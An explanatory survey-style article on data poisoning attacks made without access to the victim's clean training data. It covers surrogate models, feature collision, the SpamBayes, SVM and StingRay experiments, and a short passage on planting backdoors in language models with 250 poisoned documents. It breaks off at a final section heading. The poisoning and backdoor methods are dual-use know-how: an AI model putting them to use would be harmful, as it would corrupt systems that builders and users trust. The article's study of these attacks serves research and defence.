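# Data poisoning without access to the victim's clean training data

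## What the attacker cannot see, and what it can use instead

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the data a machine learning system learns from, to change how the finished model behaves. The first known case dates from 2006 and concerned software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Attacks on spam filters, image classifiers and language models followed. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can read all the data the system's builder has collected. Outsiders who contribute data to someone else's system can rarely do that, so they have to plan using a rough idea of what kind of data the builder wants and any similar data they have.

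### Training data and the aims of poisoning

Suppose a company wants a face classifier, a program that takes a photo and returns a name. It asks a few hundred people to send in photos of themselves. These photos, each labelled with a name, are the training data. During training, an algorithm runs the photos through a neural network, compares the names it outputs with the labels, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the errors. The network has two parts. A feature extractor turns each photo into a vector, a list of numbers, and similar faces should get vectors that are close together. A final classifier then assigns a name to each region of the vector space.

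Any contributor could be an attacker. The company is then the victim, though "victim" also refers to the model it trains. The clean data is everything in the training set that the attacker did not supply or alter.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguish three aims. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy. For example, a contributor sends in wrongly named photos until the classifier confuses people unrelated to those photos. A targeted attack changes the model's answer for one chosen input and leaves its other answers alone. The contributor might want the classifier to identify a particular photo of a colleague as the contributor. A backdoor attack teaches the model to react to a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. If the trigger is a certain pair of sunglasses, the classifier works normally until somebody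 puts them on, and then it returns the name the attacker chose.

A company that tests its classifier before release will usually notice a general loss of accuracy. Targeted attacks and backdoors barely change the test accuracy, but a backdoor also requires the attacker to get an input containing the trigger into the finished system. If the company's staff check each photo against its label, crude mislabelling fails, and the attacker needs clean-label poison, which consists of slightly altered photos whose labels still look right to a human.

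### Inserting data without seeing the rest

A contributor to the face classifier controls their own photos completely and sees nobody else's. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and adds that a contributor often does not know which other people the classifier will cover. Both NIST and Cinà and colleagues treat an attacker's ability to add data to a training set as separate from the attacker's knowledge of its other contents.

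The same gap exists on the web. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to. Someone with a few Reddit accounts could have added pages to its training data. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to faulty data in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers would pick it up. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. A website owner can take part without seeing the dataset the code would join. It is unclear whether the code does any damage, since the companies may filter it out.

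Sometimes the attacker has a partial view. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two web-scale collections of captioned images, by buying expired domains. In the smaller collection, that is about 40,000 images. Both collections are published lists of web addresses, so this adversary could also have read the rest, but it could not have known what a given victim would filter out or add. In other cases, an attacker can see the data but not change it. Anybody can download CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and study every image without being able to change the copy on a company's server.

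Researchers often assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, which means knowing the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained model. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that this assumption gives an upper bound on the damage, and so tests a learning algorithm in the worst case. The assumption is not meant to describe what an ordinary contributor knows.

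The labels "white-box" (full knowledge) and "black-box" (little or none) are a poor guide to what an attacker knew about the data. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) called a victim black-box if the attacker had not used its network architecture, but in their main experiments the attacker's models had trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this confusion by using separate notation for an attacker who lacks the data and one who lacks the algorithm.

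### What the attacker may hold

An attacker who can't see the clean data may still know its distribution, which is the statistical pattern behind the victim's examples. For instance, the attacker may know how often each kind of photo appears, but not which photos the company received. This is a strong assumption in mathematical work, because someone who knows the exact distribution can generate as many typical training sets as they like, and lacks only the knowledge of which one the victim has. In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of face photos, so an attacker has to estimate it from examples.

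Those examples may form a disjoint sample, which comes from the same distribution as the victim's data but shares no examples with it. A contributor might have photos of the same colleagues, from the same office camera, taken on a day whose photos the company didn't use. Jagielski and colleagues studied an attacker in this position. It can add points to the training set but can't alter existing ones, and it never learns which points the victim uses. It has an auxiliary dataset from the same distribution and knows the victim's loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and, in all but one set of experiments, the model's architecture. The researchers considered it reasonable to assume the attacker has an auxiliary dataset because so many datasets are public.

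The attacker may instead have part of the real training set. If a tenth of the photos sent to the company are also in a shared album, a contributor with access to the album knows that tenth exactly and can only guess at the rest.

Zeng and colleagues assumed less than any of this. Their attacker has representative examples of only one class, the one into which the backdoor should steer other inputs, plus task-related images from other classes and another source. For the face classifier, these would be the contributor's own photos and photos of strangers' faces from the internet, taken in different light and against different backgrounds. In their experiments, they took the extra images from different datasets than the victim's to keep the two strictly separate.

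### From substitute data to poison

Whatever the attacker collects to stand in for the clean data is substitute data. Most poisoning attacks without full knowledge, Cinà and colleagues found, put it to use through a second model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker collects substitute data.
2. It trains a surrogate model on that data. The attacker can inspect this model freely and uses it to predict how the victim will respond.
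3. It chooses poison that works on the surrogate.
4. It submits the poison to the victim, who trains on it together with clean data that the attacker has never seen.

Choosing the poison is the hardest part, because a poisoned example has no effect until a model trains on it, and every change to the poison produces a different trained model. Muñoz-González and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the substitute data in two. The attacker trains the surrogate on one part plus the poison, measures the harm on the other part, and then adjusts the poison to increase that harm.

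Targeted attacks on images often use a shortcut called feature collision, which Zhu and colleagues describe. The attacker alters a photo of themselves, slightly enough that a human would still accept its label, until the surrogate's feature extractor gives it nearly the same vector as the colleague's photo. A victim model that learns to label the altered photo with the attacker's name is then likely to give the colleague's photo the same name. Researchers say an attack transfers if poison made on the surrogate also works on the victim.

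The attacker cannot test the poison on the victim's model, because that model has not been trained yet and the poison will help shape it. By contrast, someone trying to fool a finished classifier with an altered input can often query it and observe its answers, and the classifier stays the same in the meantime.

### Two sources of error

The attack can fail because the surrogate differs from the victim. Networks with different architectures or random starting values learn different feature spaces even from identical data, and training on different data makes those spaces differ more. This matters for feature collision because a poison that lies close to the target in one feature space may not lie close to it in another. Zhu and colleagues expected models trained on similar data to have enough in common for some poisons to transfer, and they used surrogates of several architectures at once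 so that the poison would not depend on the quirks of one.

The poison may also depend on clean examples that the victim does not have. An attacker who follows Muñoz-González and colleagues tunes the poison while the surrogate trains on both poison and substitute data, so the poison suits that mixture.

A hypothetical case isolates this error. Suppose the attacker and victim use the same public feature extractor, so the attacker measures every distance correctly, and the final classifier gives a new photo the name of the nearest training photo. In the substitute data, the colleague's closest photo is at distance 5 from the target photo, so a poison at distance 4 would give the target the wrong name. But the victim has another photo of the colleague at distance 3, so the target still gets the right name. In practice the two errors occur together, because the clean data also shapes the feature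 extractor.

Researchers disagree about how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker has to rely on substitutes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, gave their attacker full access to the data and the training scheme, arguing that attacks through surrogate models "suffer a severe performance drop". Zhu and colleagues were more optimistic about their own attack, at least against victims who keep a ready-made feature extractor fixed and train only the final classifier.

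### Success, poisoning rate and overlap

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or for a backdoor the share of inputs with the trigger, on which the victim gives the output the attacker wants. It does not suit indiscriminate attacks, which lower the victim's accuracy instead. An average success rate can also mislead, because the same attack can look much stronger or weaker with a different choice of targets. Xu and colleagues ran a targeted attack on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, aimed each image at all nine other classes, and ran eight trials of each of the 900 combinations. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded in every trial and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

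The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the whole training set, though papers sometimes use another base. If ten people supply 5,000 photos each, 25 poisoned photos of one person are 0.5% of that person's photos and 0.05% of the set. Zeng and colleagues report both percentages for the same attack. The rate is also ambiguous when training has two stages. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the victims first trained a feature extractor on up to 48,000 images and then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a separate set of 500. The five poisoned images were in the smaller set and made up 1% of it, or about 0.01% of all 48,500 images.

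For very large training sets, the number of poisoned documents can be more informative than the poisoning rate, their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models of several sizes, using 250 poisoned documents per model. The rate was 0.0035% for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, although the first rate is more than twenty times the second.

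Overlap is the share of the victim's clean examples that the attacker also holds. The base is the victim's set, and this matters whenever the two sets differ in size. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker's surrogates trained on the first 2,400 images of each CIFAR-10 class. The attacker's sample stayed the same while the feature extractors of three groups of victims trained on different images:

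| Victim's images in each class | Shared with the attacker | Share of the victim's set (overlap) | Share of the attacker's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,800 | 2,400 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,201 to 3,600 | 1,200 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,401 to 4,800 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same attacker sample thus has an overlap of 50% or 0%, depending on the victim. The two 50% cases also differ, because in one of them the victim's set contains every image the attacker holds. That victim also trained on twice as much data as the others, which could itself change how well the poison works. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a later paper on the same kind of attack, kept the victims' data fixed and varied the attacker's sample instead. The victims always trained on images 1 to 2,400 of each class, while the attacker held images 1,201 to 3,600 for a 50% overlap or images 2,401 to 4,800 for none. All these sets are the same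 size, so the overlap percentage is the same whether it is measured against the attacker's set or the victim's.

Substitute data can vary widely in quality even when none of it appears in the victim's training set. One attacker might have thousands of other photos of the same people, taken with the same camera, while another has only strangers' faces from the internet.

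## 2008 to 2017: substitute data in attacks on spam filters and linear models

Spam filters were an early target for poisoning because they learn from mail that anybody can send. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, examined a claim by Postini, an email security company, about spam padded with ordinary words. If such a message gets past the filter and the user marks it as spam, the filter starts to associate the ordinary words with spam and may block legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) measured how much damage an attacker could do this way without reading the victim's mail.

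### Word lists as substitute data

The researchers attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker can freely write the body of its emails but not the headers, and the victim always correctly labels these emails as spam. The attacker wants the retrained filter to block so much legitimate mail, or "ham", that the victim turns the filter off and sees the spammer's advertisements.

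SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam):

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of training spam emails that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of training ham emails that do. The filter smooths the word scores, then combines those of the most informative words in a new email into a message score. It labels the email ham if the message score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

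Suppose a victim has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, and a word occurs in 50 of the ham and 5 of the spam. Its score, before smoothing, is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.68. A word that occurs in 1,000 ham and 100 spam emails also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.16. The attacker doesn't know these counts and doesn't need to, because including a word never lowers its score.

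Nelson and colleagues described the attacker's knowledge as a vector $\mathbf{p}$, which gives the probability that each word appears in the victim's next legitimate email. The attacker picks the attack email $\mathbf{a}$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m}\sim\mathbf{p}}\left[I_{\mathbf{a}}(\mathbf{m})\right]$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the next legitimate email and $I_{\mathbf{a}}(\mathbf{m})$ is its message score once the filter has trained on $\mathbf{a}$. Adding a word to the attack leaves the scores of other words unchanged, and raising a word's score never lowers the message score. So an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including every possible word. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can approximate this with a dictionary. If the attacker knows the text of one email it wants blocked, the words of that email are enough.

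Nelson and colleagues compared three word sources for the broad attack. The first was the GNU Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words. The second was a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early internet discussion system, and it included slang and common misspellings. The third was a simulated ideal attack containing every possible word, which no attacker could send in practice. The victim's mail came from a public research corpus of 92,189 emails, built from the energy company Enron's mail. In the main experiment, the victim trained on 10,000 of these emails, half of them spam, and attack emails made up 0.1% to 10% of the training set.

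At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 101 attack emails, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell list was longer but did significantly less damage, while the ideal attack quickly made the filter label all ham as spam. The researchers judged that at 1%, most users would gain nothing from the filter under any of the three attacks. The Usenet list's advantage over the Aspell list fits the arithmetic above, since a few attack emails can greatly change the scores of slang and misspellings.

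Every attack email contained a whole word list, so the poisoning rate, which counts messages, understates the size of the attack. At a rate of 2%, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set.

The researchers also tested the attack on a single known email. A contractor, for example, might use it to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The attacker guessed each word of the target email with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 changed the filter's label for 60% of the 20 target emails. The paper reports this as 16% of the original training emails, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the poisoning rate is uncertain.

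The researchers proposed a defence that trains small filters with and without a suspect email, and rejects the email if including it causes many more errors on mail the victim already has. In a preliminary test, it caught every word-list email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not pick out emails aimed at a single target, because they affect how the filter classifies a future message that the attacker knows something about and the victim has not yet received.

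### Optimised poison for support vector machines

The word-list attack relies on SpamBayes scoring each word separately, and Muñoz-González and colleagues later remarked that such attacks do not generalise easily to other learning algorithms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presented a method that calculates the poison from the mathematics of the learning algorithm. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. Only the training examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. The effect of a poisoned example therefore depends on the other examples near the boundary, so the clean data matters much more to the attacker than it did with SpamBayes.

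The attacker starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the other class's label. It trains the SVM on the clean data plus this example and measures the loss on a separate validation set:

$$L(x_c)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $x_c$ is the poisoned example, $x_k$ is one of the $m$ validation examples, $y_k$ is its correct label (+1 or −1), and $f_{x_c}(x_k)$ is its score from an SVM trained with the poison. A validation example adds nothing to the sum if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. The attacker finds the small change to $x_c$ that would increase the loss fastest, makes it, retrains and repeats. The steps must be small because the calculation holds only while the same examples remain support vectors.

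Biggio and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using pairs such as 7 and 1. The SVM trained on 100 clean images, and the attacker used 500 others for validation. In the runs they showed, a single poisoned image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image that the attacker had not optimised did much less harm. The error grew steadily with more poisoned images, but it varied a lot between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small training and validation sets.

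The attacker in these experiments knew all 100 clean training images. Biggio and colleagues called this assumption generally unrealistic and, citing the SpamBayes study, suggested that a real attacker could instead draw a substitute training set from the same distribution, but they did not test this. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) later restated the attack within an explicit model of the adversary and noted that poisoning can affect classifiers that retrain on data collected during their use.

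### The two-level problem

Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote the attacker's task in a form that covers the SVM attack and many others:

$$\mathcal{D}_c^{\star}\in\arg\max_{\mathcal{D}_c'\in\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)}\;L(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{val}},\hat{w})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\hat{w}\in\arg\min_{w'}\;\mathcal{L}(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{tr}}\cup\mathcal{D}_c',\,w')$$

The symbols have these meanings:

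- $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the attacker's initial set of poisoned examples, and $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ contains every altered version of it that the attacker could submit.
- $\mathcal{D}_c'$ is one such version, and $\mathcal{D}_c^{\star}$ is the most harmful one.
- $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{tr}}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{val}}$ are two separate parts of the substitute data, one for training and one for validation.
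- $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises in training, and $L$ is the loss that the attacker uses to measure harm.
- $w'$ stands for any candidate setting of the model's parameters, and $\hat{w}$ is the setting that training arrives at.

A hat marks whatever the attacker has to estimate or replace. In the lower line, the inner problem, the attacker trains the surrogate model on substitute data plus poison. In the upper line, the outer problem, the attacker searches for the poison that makes the resulting model do worst on the validation data. The calculation takes a lot of computation because the inner problem has to be solved again whenever the poison changes.

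An attacker with perfect knowledge puts the victim's real clean data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}$, in the inner problem. An attacker without it uses $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{tr}}$ and submits the resulting poison. The victim then solves a different training problem:

$$w\in\arg\min_{w'}\;\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}\cup\mathcal{D}_c^{\star},\,w')$$

The attacker has optimised the harm to $\hat{w}$, although the aim is to harm $w$. The validation data is a smaller problem, because even an attacker who knows the whole training set has to use a sample in place of the inputs the victim's model will later receive, as Biggio and colleagues did.

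The outer problem can also describe an attacker who wants the model to make particular errors, such as classifying 8s as 3s. The attacker relabels the 8s in the validation set as 3s and looks for poison that minimises the loss on these false labels.

### Unknown data and unknown learners

Muñoz-González and colleagues named three settings, which differ in what the attacker knows. The features are the measurements that represent each example.

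| Setting | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (PK) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (LK-SD) | Substitute | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (LK-SL) | Known | Known | Substitute | Estimated |

None of these three covers an attacker who has neither the data nor the algorithm. Work in 2018 and 2019 divided the attacker's knowledge into finer categories.

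The main technical contribution of the paper was a cheaper way to find out how the poison changes the trained model. Earlier methods assumed that training had reached an exact minimum of $\mathcal{L}$. At a minimum the slope is zero, so one can calculate how the parameters must shift to keep it at zero when a poisoned example $x_c$ moves. This gives the direction in which to move the example:

$$\nabla_{x_c}L-(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

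The first term is any direct effect of the example on the validation loss, and the rest is its effect through training. From right to left, $\nabla_w L$ measures how the validation loss responds to the parameters, the inverted matrix describes how the parameters respond to a change in the slope of the training loss, and $\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}$ describes how the example changes that slope. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for the largest network in the paper, with more than 450,000 parameters, it would have over 200 billion entries.

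Back-gradient optimisation doesn't need the matrix or the exact minimum. The attacker trains the surrogate for a fixed number of steps, between 60 and 200 in the experiments where the paper gives a figure. The attacker then reverses the training one parameter update at a time, adding up the poisoned example's influence at each step. Reversing the updates recovers the earlier parameters, so they don't have to be stored. The method made it feasible to optimise poison directly on a neural network. It doesn't make up for missing data, because the attacker still trains the surrogate on whatever data they have.

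The paper contains no results for unknown training data. In the experiments on spam and ransomware detection, the attacker had the victim's exact training set of 100 examples. In the limited-knowledge runs, the attacker knew everything except the victim's learning algorithm. An attacker with perfect knowledge who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error rate of two linear classifiers on the spam data to as much as 30%, and of a small neural network to as much as 25%. When the algorithm was unknown, poisoning examples made using one linear classifier worked about as well on the other and had a weaker but noticeable effect on the network. Examples made using the network were much less effective against the linear classifiers.

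A small experiment on handwritten digits shows how much an attack can weaken when the attacker is wrong only about the victim's learning algorithm. The researchers added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Poison made for logistic regression, a linear classifier, raised that classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while poison made for a convolutional neural network barely affected the network. When the researchers swapped the poisons, the network was unaffected, and logistic regression suffered no more than it did from random mislabelling.

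### A direct comparison on PDF malware

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) had already tested the setting where the attacker doesn't know the victim's training data. They attacked linear models that detect malicious PDF files, once with the victim's training data and once with substitute data. The models count keywords in a file's internal structure and give each keyword a weight. Such models can also perform feature selection, which means deciding which keywords to rely on. The attacks targeted three types: LASSO, which sets many weights to exactly zero; ridge regression, which makes weights smaller without removing them; and the elastic net, which combines the two.

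The dataset contained 5,993 malicious files from a public malware collection and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. The list of 114 keywords came from the first 1,000 files. The rest supplied five random training sets of 300 files for the victim, each with a test set of 5,000 files, and five more sets of 300 files for the attacker with limited knowledge. This attacker knew the keywords and the learning algorithm but not the victim's 300 files. It maximised the surrogate's loss on the substitute files, excluding the poisoned ones, so it did not set aside a validation set.

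At the highest poisoning rate, the attacker added 75 poisoned files to the victim's 300, so they made up 20% of the combined set. LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%, and the errors of the elastic net and ridge regression rose slightly less. Random mislabelling did much less damage. The researchers found "no substantial differences" between attackers with the real data and attackers with substitutes, and concluded that an attacker can reliably construct poisoned files without access to the training data.

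The attack also disrupted the choice of keywords. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues compared the $k$ most heavily weighted keywords before and after poisoning, using the index

$$I_C=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

where $d$ is the total number of keywords and $r$ is the number that appear in both selections. The index is 1 if the selections are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. With 114 keywords and selections of 30, two random selections share about 8. For LASSO and the elastic net, the index quickly fell towards zero as the poisoning rate rose, and less than 5% of poison was enough to make LASSO's choice almost random. Ridge regression held up better, possibly because it spreads its weights over more keywords.

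### What random splits can test

Shared files are unlikely to explain why the substitutes worked so well. The paper does not state whether the attacker's and victim's sets were disjoint, but if the researchers drew each set independently from the remaining 10,944 files, an attacker's set would contain on average only about 8 of the victim's 300 files, or just under 3%.

A better explanation is that the two sets were nearly interchangeable. Both came from the same collection and had the same sources, labels and number of files. Xiao and colleagues improved the poison with a calculation that depends on averages over the training data, such as the mean count of each keyword and how often keywords occur together. Two random samples from one collection have similar averages, so they lead to similar poison. The experiment therefore measures only how much an attacker loses by not knowing which 300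 files the victim drew. For these simple models and this indiscriminate attack, the attacker lost very little, although five runs may have been too few to detect a small difference.

A real attacker would have to gather its own PDF files, perhaps from another source or year, and might have far fewer of them. The keywords could then occur at different rates, and a random split of one collection cannot be used to measure how much this would weaken the attack. The attacker in the experiment was also given the right 114 keywords, which the researchers had derived from the same collection. The result is little evidence about targeted attacks, which can depend on the few clean examples closest to the target rather than on averages over the whole set.

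The older SpamBayes experiment was more demanding in this respect, because its substitute data, a dictionary and a collection of Usenet postings, differed greatly from a company's email. The choice between them changed the damage considerably. But the attacker only had to decide which words to include, and did not need a surrogate model to predict how the filter would respond. None of these studies tested poison optimised on a surrogate whose training data came from a different source than the victim's.

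## 2018 and 2019: measuring each kind of missing knowledge separately

The settings that Muñoz-González and colleagues defined in 2017 treat the training data as either known or unknown, so they do not cover an attacker who holds only a tenth of it. They also assume that the attacker always knows the features. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposed a finer scheme and used it to test a targeted attack while limiting one kind of knowledge at a time.

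### The FAIL model

FAIL stands for four things that an attacker can have to different degrees:

- Features: the measurements of each example that the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm the attacker uses for its surrogate, which may differ from the victim's in type, size or settings.
- Instances: the labelled training examples the attacker holds.
- Leverage: the features the attacker can change.

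Limited leverage, meaning limited control, can stop most attacks even when the attacker knows everything. One system in the study uses Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases to predict which software flaws hackers will exploit. The attacker can post tweets but can't edit the databases. Even with full knowledge, the attacker succeeded in only 6% of attempts.

The four can vary independently. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector whose architecture is publicly known, whose training data comes from customers' machines and is private, and whose features are partly known and partly secret. Calling an attack on this detector "black-box" would not show which of these the attacker lacks. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), a paper on poisoning regression models, uses the term for an attacker who doesn't have the victim's training set.

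Instances need their own scale because missing examples can make the attacker overestimate its chances even when it knows everything else, as in the earlier case of the colleague's photo at distance 3. Suciu and colleagues place an attacker on this scale by asking whether it knows all or part of the training set and whether it has enough examples to train a good surrogate. These are separate questions because an attacker can have plenty of examples even if none of them are in the victim's training set.

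They applied the scheme to four earlier poisoning attacks and credited two with testing instance knowledge. One of the two was the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, although the paper on that attack has no results for unknown training data.

### How StingRay works

The study's attack is called StingRay. Suppose the attacker has written a malicious Android app, the target, and wants a detector to classify it as benign. The attacker can add apps to the training data but does not choose their labels, so it searches its own sample for base examples, which are benign apps that already resemble the target. It copies base examples and changes a few features in each copy to match the target's. The copies take on different features, so none looks much like the target, but together they teach the detector to associate the target's features with benign apps.

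The attacker keeps adding poisoned examples and retraining its surrogate until the surrogate misclassifies the target or their number reaches a set limit. The full attack also discards any poisoned example that does noticeable damage by itself, to get past defences like the one Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters. Suciu and colleagues left out this step when they tested the effects of missing knowledge, so that it wouldn't confound the comparison.

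They report three success rates. Perceived success is the share of attempts that work on the surrogate. Actual success is the share that work on the victim if the attacker submits only the poison that worked on the surrogate. Potential success is the share that would work on the victim if the attacker submitted everything. All three appear to be shares of all attempts, because each is 50% when the attacker has full knowledge of the malware detector. If actual success were a share of only the submitted attacks, it would be 100% in that case.

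### Malware: sample size and overlap

The malware detector was a reimplementation of Drebin, a linear SVM that reads 545,333 yes-or-no features of an app, such as the permissions it requests. The victim trained on 85,148 apps. The researchers made 1,717 attempts in each condition, with at most 425 poisoned apps per attempt, or 0.5% of the training set. They varied the attacker's sample as follows:

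| Attacker's sample | Overlap (share of the victim's 85,148 apps) | Perceived success | Actual success | Potential success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 85,148 of the victim's apps | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8,514 of the victim's apps | 10% | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| 8,514 other apps | 0% | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| 43,865 other apps | 0% | 36% | 29% | 39% |

The two samples of 8,514 apps isolate the effect of overlap. Holding a tenth of the real training set instead of a disjoint sample raised actual success by six points and potential success by three. Between the two disjoint samples, having about five times as many apps raised actual success by eight points and potential success by fifteen. An attacker with a large sample but none of the victim's apps thus did at least as well as one with only a tenth of the real set, so ranking them by overlap alone would be wrong.

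Sample size also affected how well the attacker could predict whether an attack would work on the victim. With 8,514 apps of either kind, only about 40% of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the victim. With 43,865 apps, about 80% did. One likely reason is dilution. Fifty poisoned apps make up 0.6% of a training set of about 8,500 but only 0.06% of the victim's, so it takes fewer of them to compromise a small surrogate, and the attacker stops adding them too early. The numbers of poisoned apps fit this explanation. Successful attacks used 57 on average with the known tenth, 62 with the small disjoint sample, 77 with the whole set and 100 with the large disjoint sample. If dilution is the cause, an attacker with a small sample could make up for some of the loss by submitting more poisoned apps than the surrogate seems to require.

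The attacker with the large disjoint sample also made the opposite mistake, since a tenth of all its attempts failed on the surrogate but would have worked on the victim.

That large sample was probably every app the victim had not trained on, because the sizes 85,148 and 43,865 add up to 129,013, which is exactly the paper's figure of 123,453 apps plus its 5,560 malicious ones. The researchers took their targets from the test data, and the paper does not say whether they removed them from the attacker's sample. A surrogate that had trained on the target with its correct label would be harder to fool, which could help explain the low perceived success of 36%. The paper also gives only one figure for each condition. With 1,717 attempts, chance in individual attacks would rarely produce a six-point gap, but the results may depend on which apps the attacker happened to hold.

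In another set of runs, the attacker could change only features from the manifest, a file that lists an app's permissions and components. These are about 40% of all features. Actual success was 32% with 85,148 apps, 16% with 8,514 and 12% with 851. Cutting the set to a tenth halved success, much as before, but a further tenfold cut lowered it by only four percentage points.

### Images: small differences and few attempts

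In the image experiments, the researchers attacked a convolutional network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They altered base images with a form of feature collision that used one of the surrogate's hidden layers. Each condition had 100 targets and a limit of 64 poisoned images.

In the two conditions the paper labels "unknown training set", the attacker still had 80% of the victim's images, plus others from the same distribution. The attacker's totals of 45,000 and 50,000 images imply 40,000 shared images plus 5,000 and 10,000 others, respectively. None of the image experiments used an attacker sample that was disjoint from the victim's images.

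| Attacker's sample | Overlap (share of the victim's 50,000 images) | Perceived success | Actual success | Potential success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 of the victim's images | 100% | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| 35,000 of the victim's images | 70% | 73% | 68% | 76% |
| 40,000 of the victim's images and 5,000 others | 80% | 82% | 69% | 74% |
| 40,000 of the victim's images and 10,000 others | 80% | 70% | 62% | 68% |

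Lacking a fifth or a third of the victim's images seems to have made little difference to this attack. Suciu and colleagues went further and concluded that success does not have to rise with knowledge. Potential success was higher with 35,000 of the victim's images than with all 50,000, and actual success fell when the attacker had 10,000 extra images instead of 5,000. But these are differences of two and seven attacks out of 100, and chance could easily produce either. Even with full knowledge, perceived and actual success differed by eight points, which the researchers traced to their software not always processing the training examples in the same order.

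The same loss of training data badly weakened an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained classifier. On handwritten digits, its success rate against the victim fell from 80% with full knowledge to 18% when the attacker had 70% of the training set. The two attacks used different datasets, so they are not strictly comparable, but sensitivity to missing data evidently depends on the attack method as well as the amount missing.

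### Base examples that the victim does not have

The researchers attributed the drop from 69% to 62% on images to base examples missing from the victim's training set. A poisoned example is a slightly altered copy of a base example. When the attacker trains the surrogate, the training set also contains the original, which is close to the copy and has the same label, so the two reinforce each other. If the base example came from the attacker's own collection, the victim may never have had it. Without this reinforcement, the attack can fail even though it worked on the surrogate.

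The mechanism is plausible and affects any attack that builds on particular clean examples, but it is probably too weak to explain the image result by itself. Extra images made up 11% of the attacker's sample in one condition and 20% in the other, so most base examples were in the victim's set both times. The malware results are a better test because the victim had all the base examples when the attacker held a tenth of the victim's apps, and none when the attacker held the disjoint sample of the same size. Actual success was 27% in the first case and 21% in the second. Absent base examples may explain that gap, but not the larger fall from 50% to 27%.

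Suciu and colleagues did not report the most direct test, which would be to remove only the base examples from the victim's data and rerun the attack. They did not establish which examples a defender would need to keep secret.

### Hidden features did more damage than hidden data

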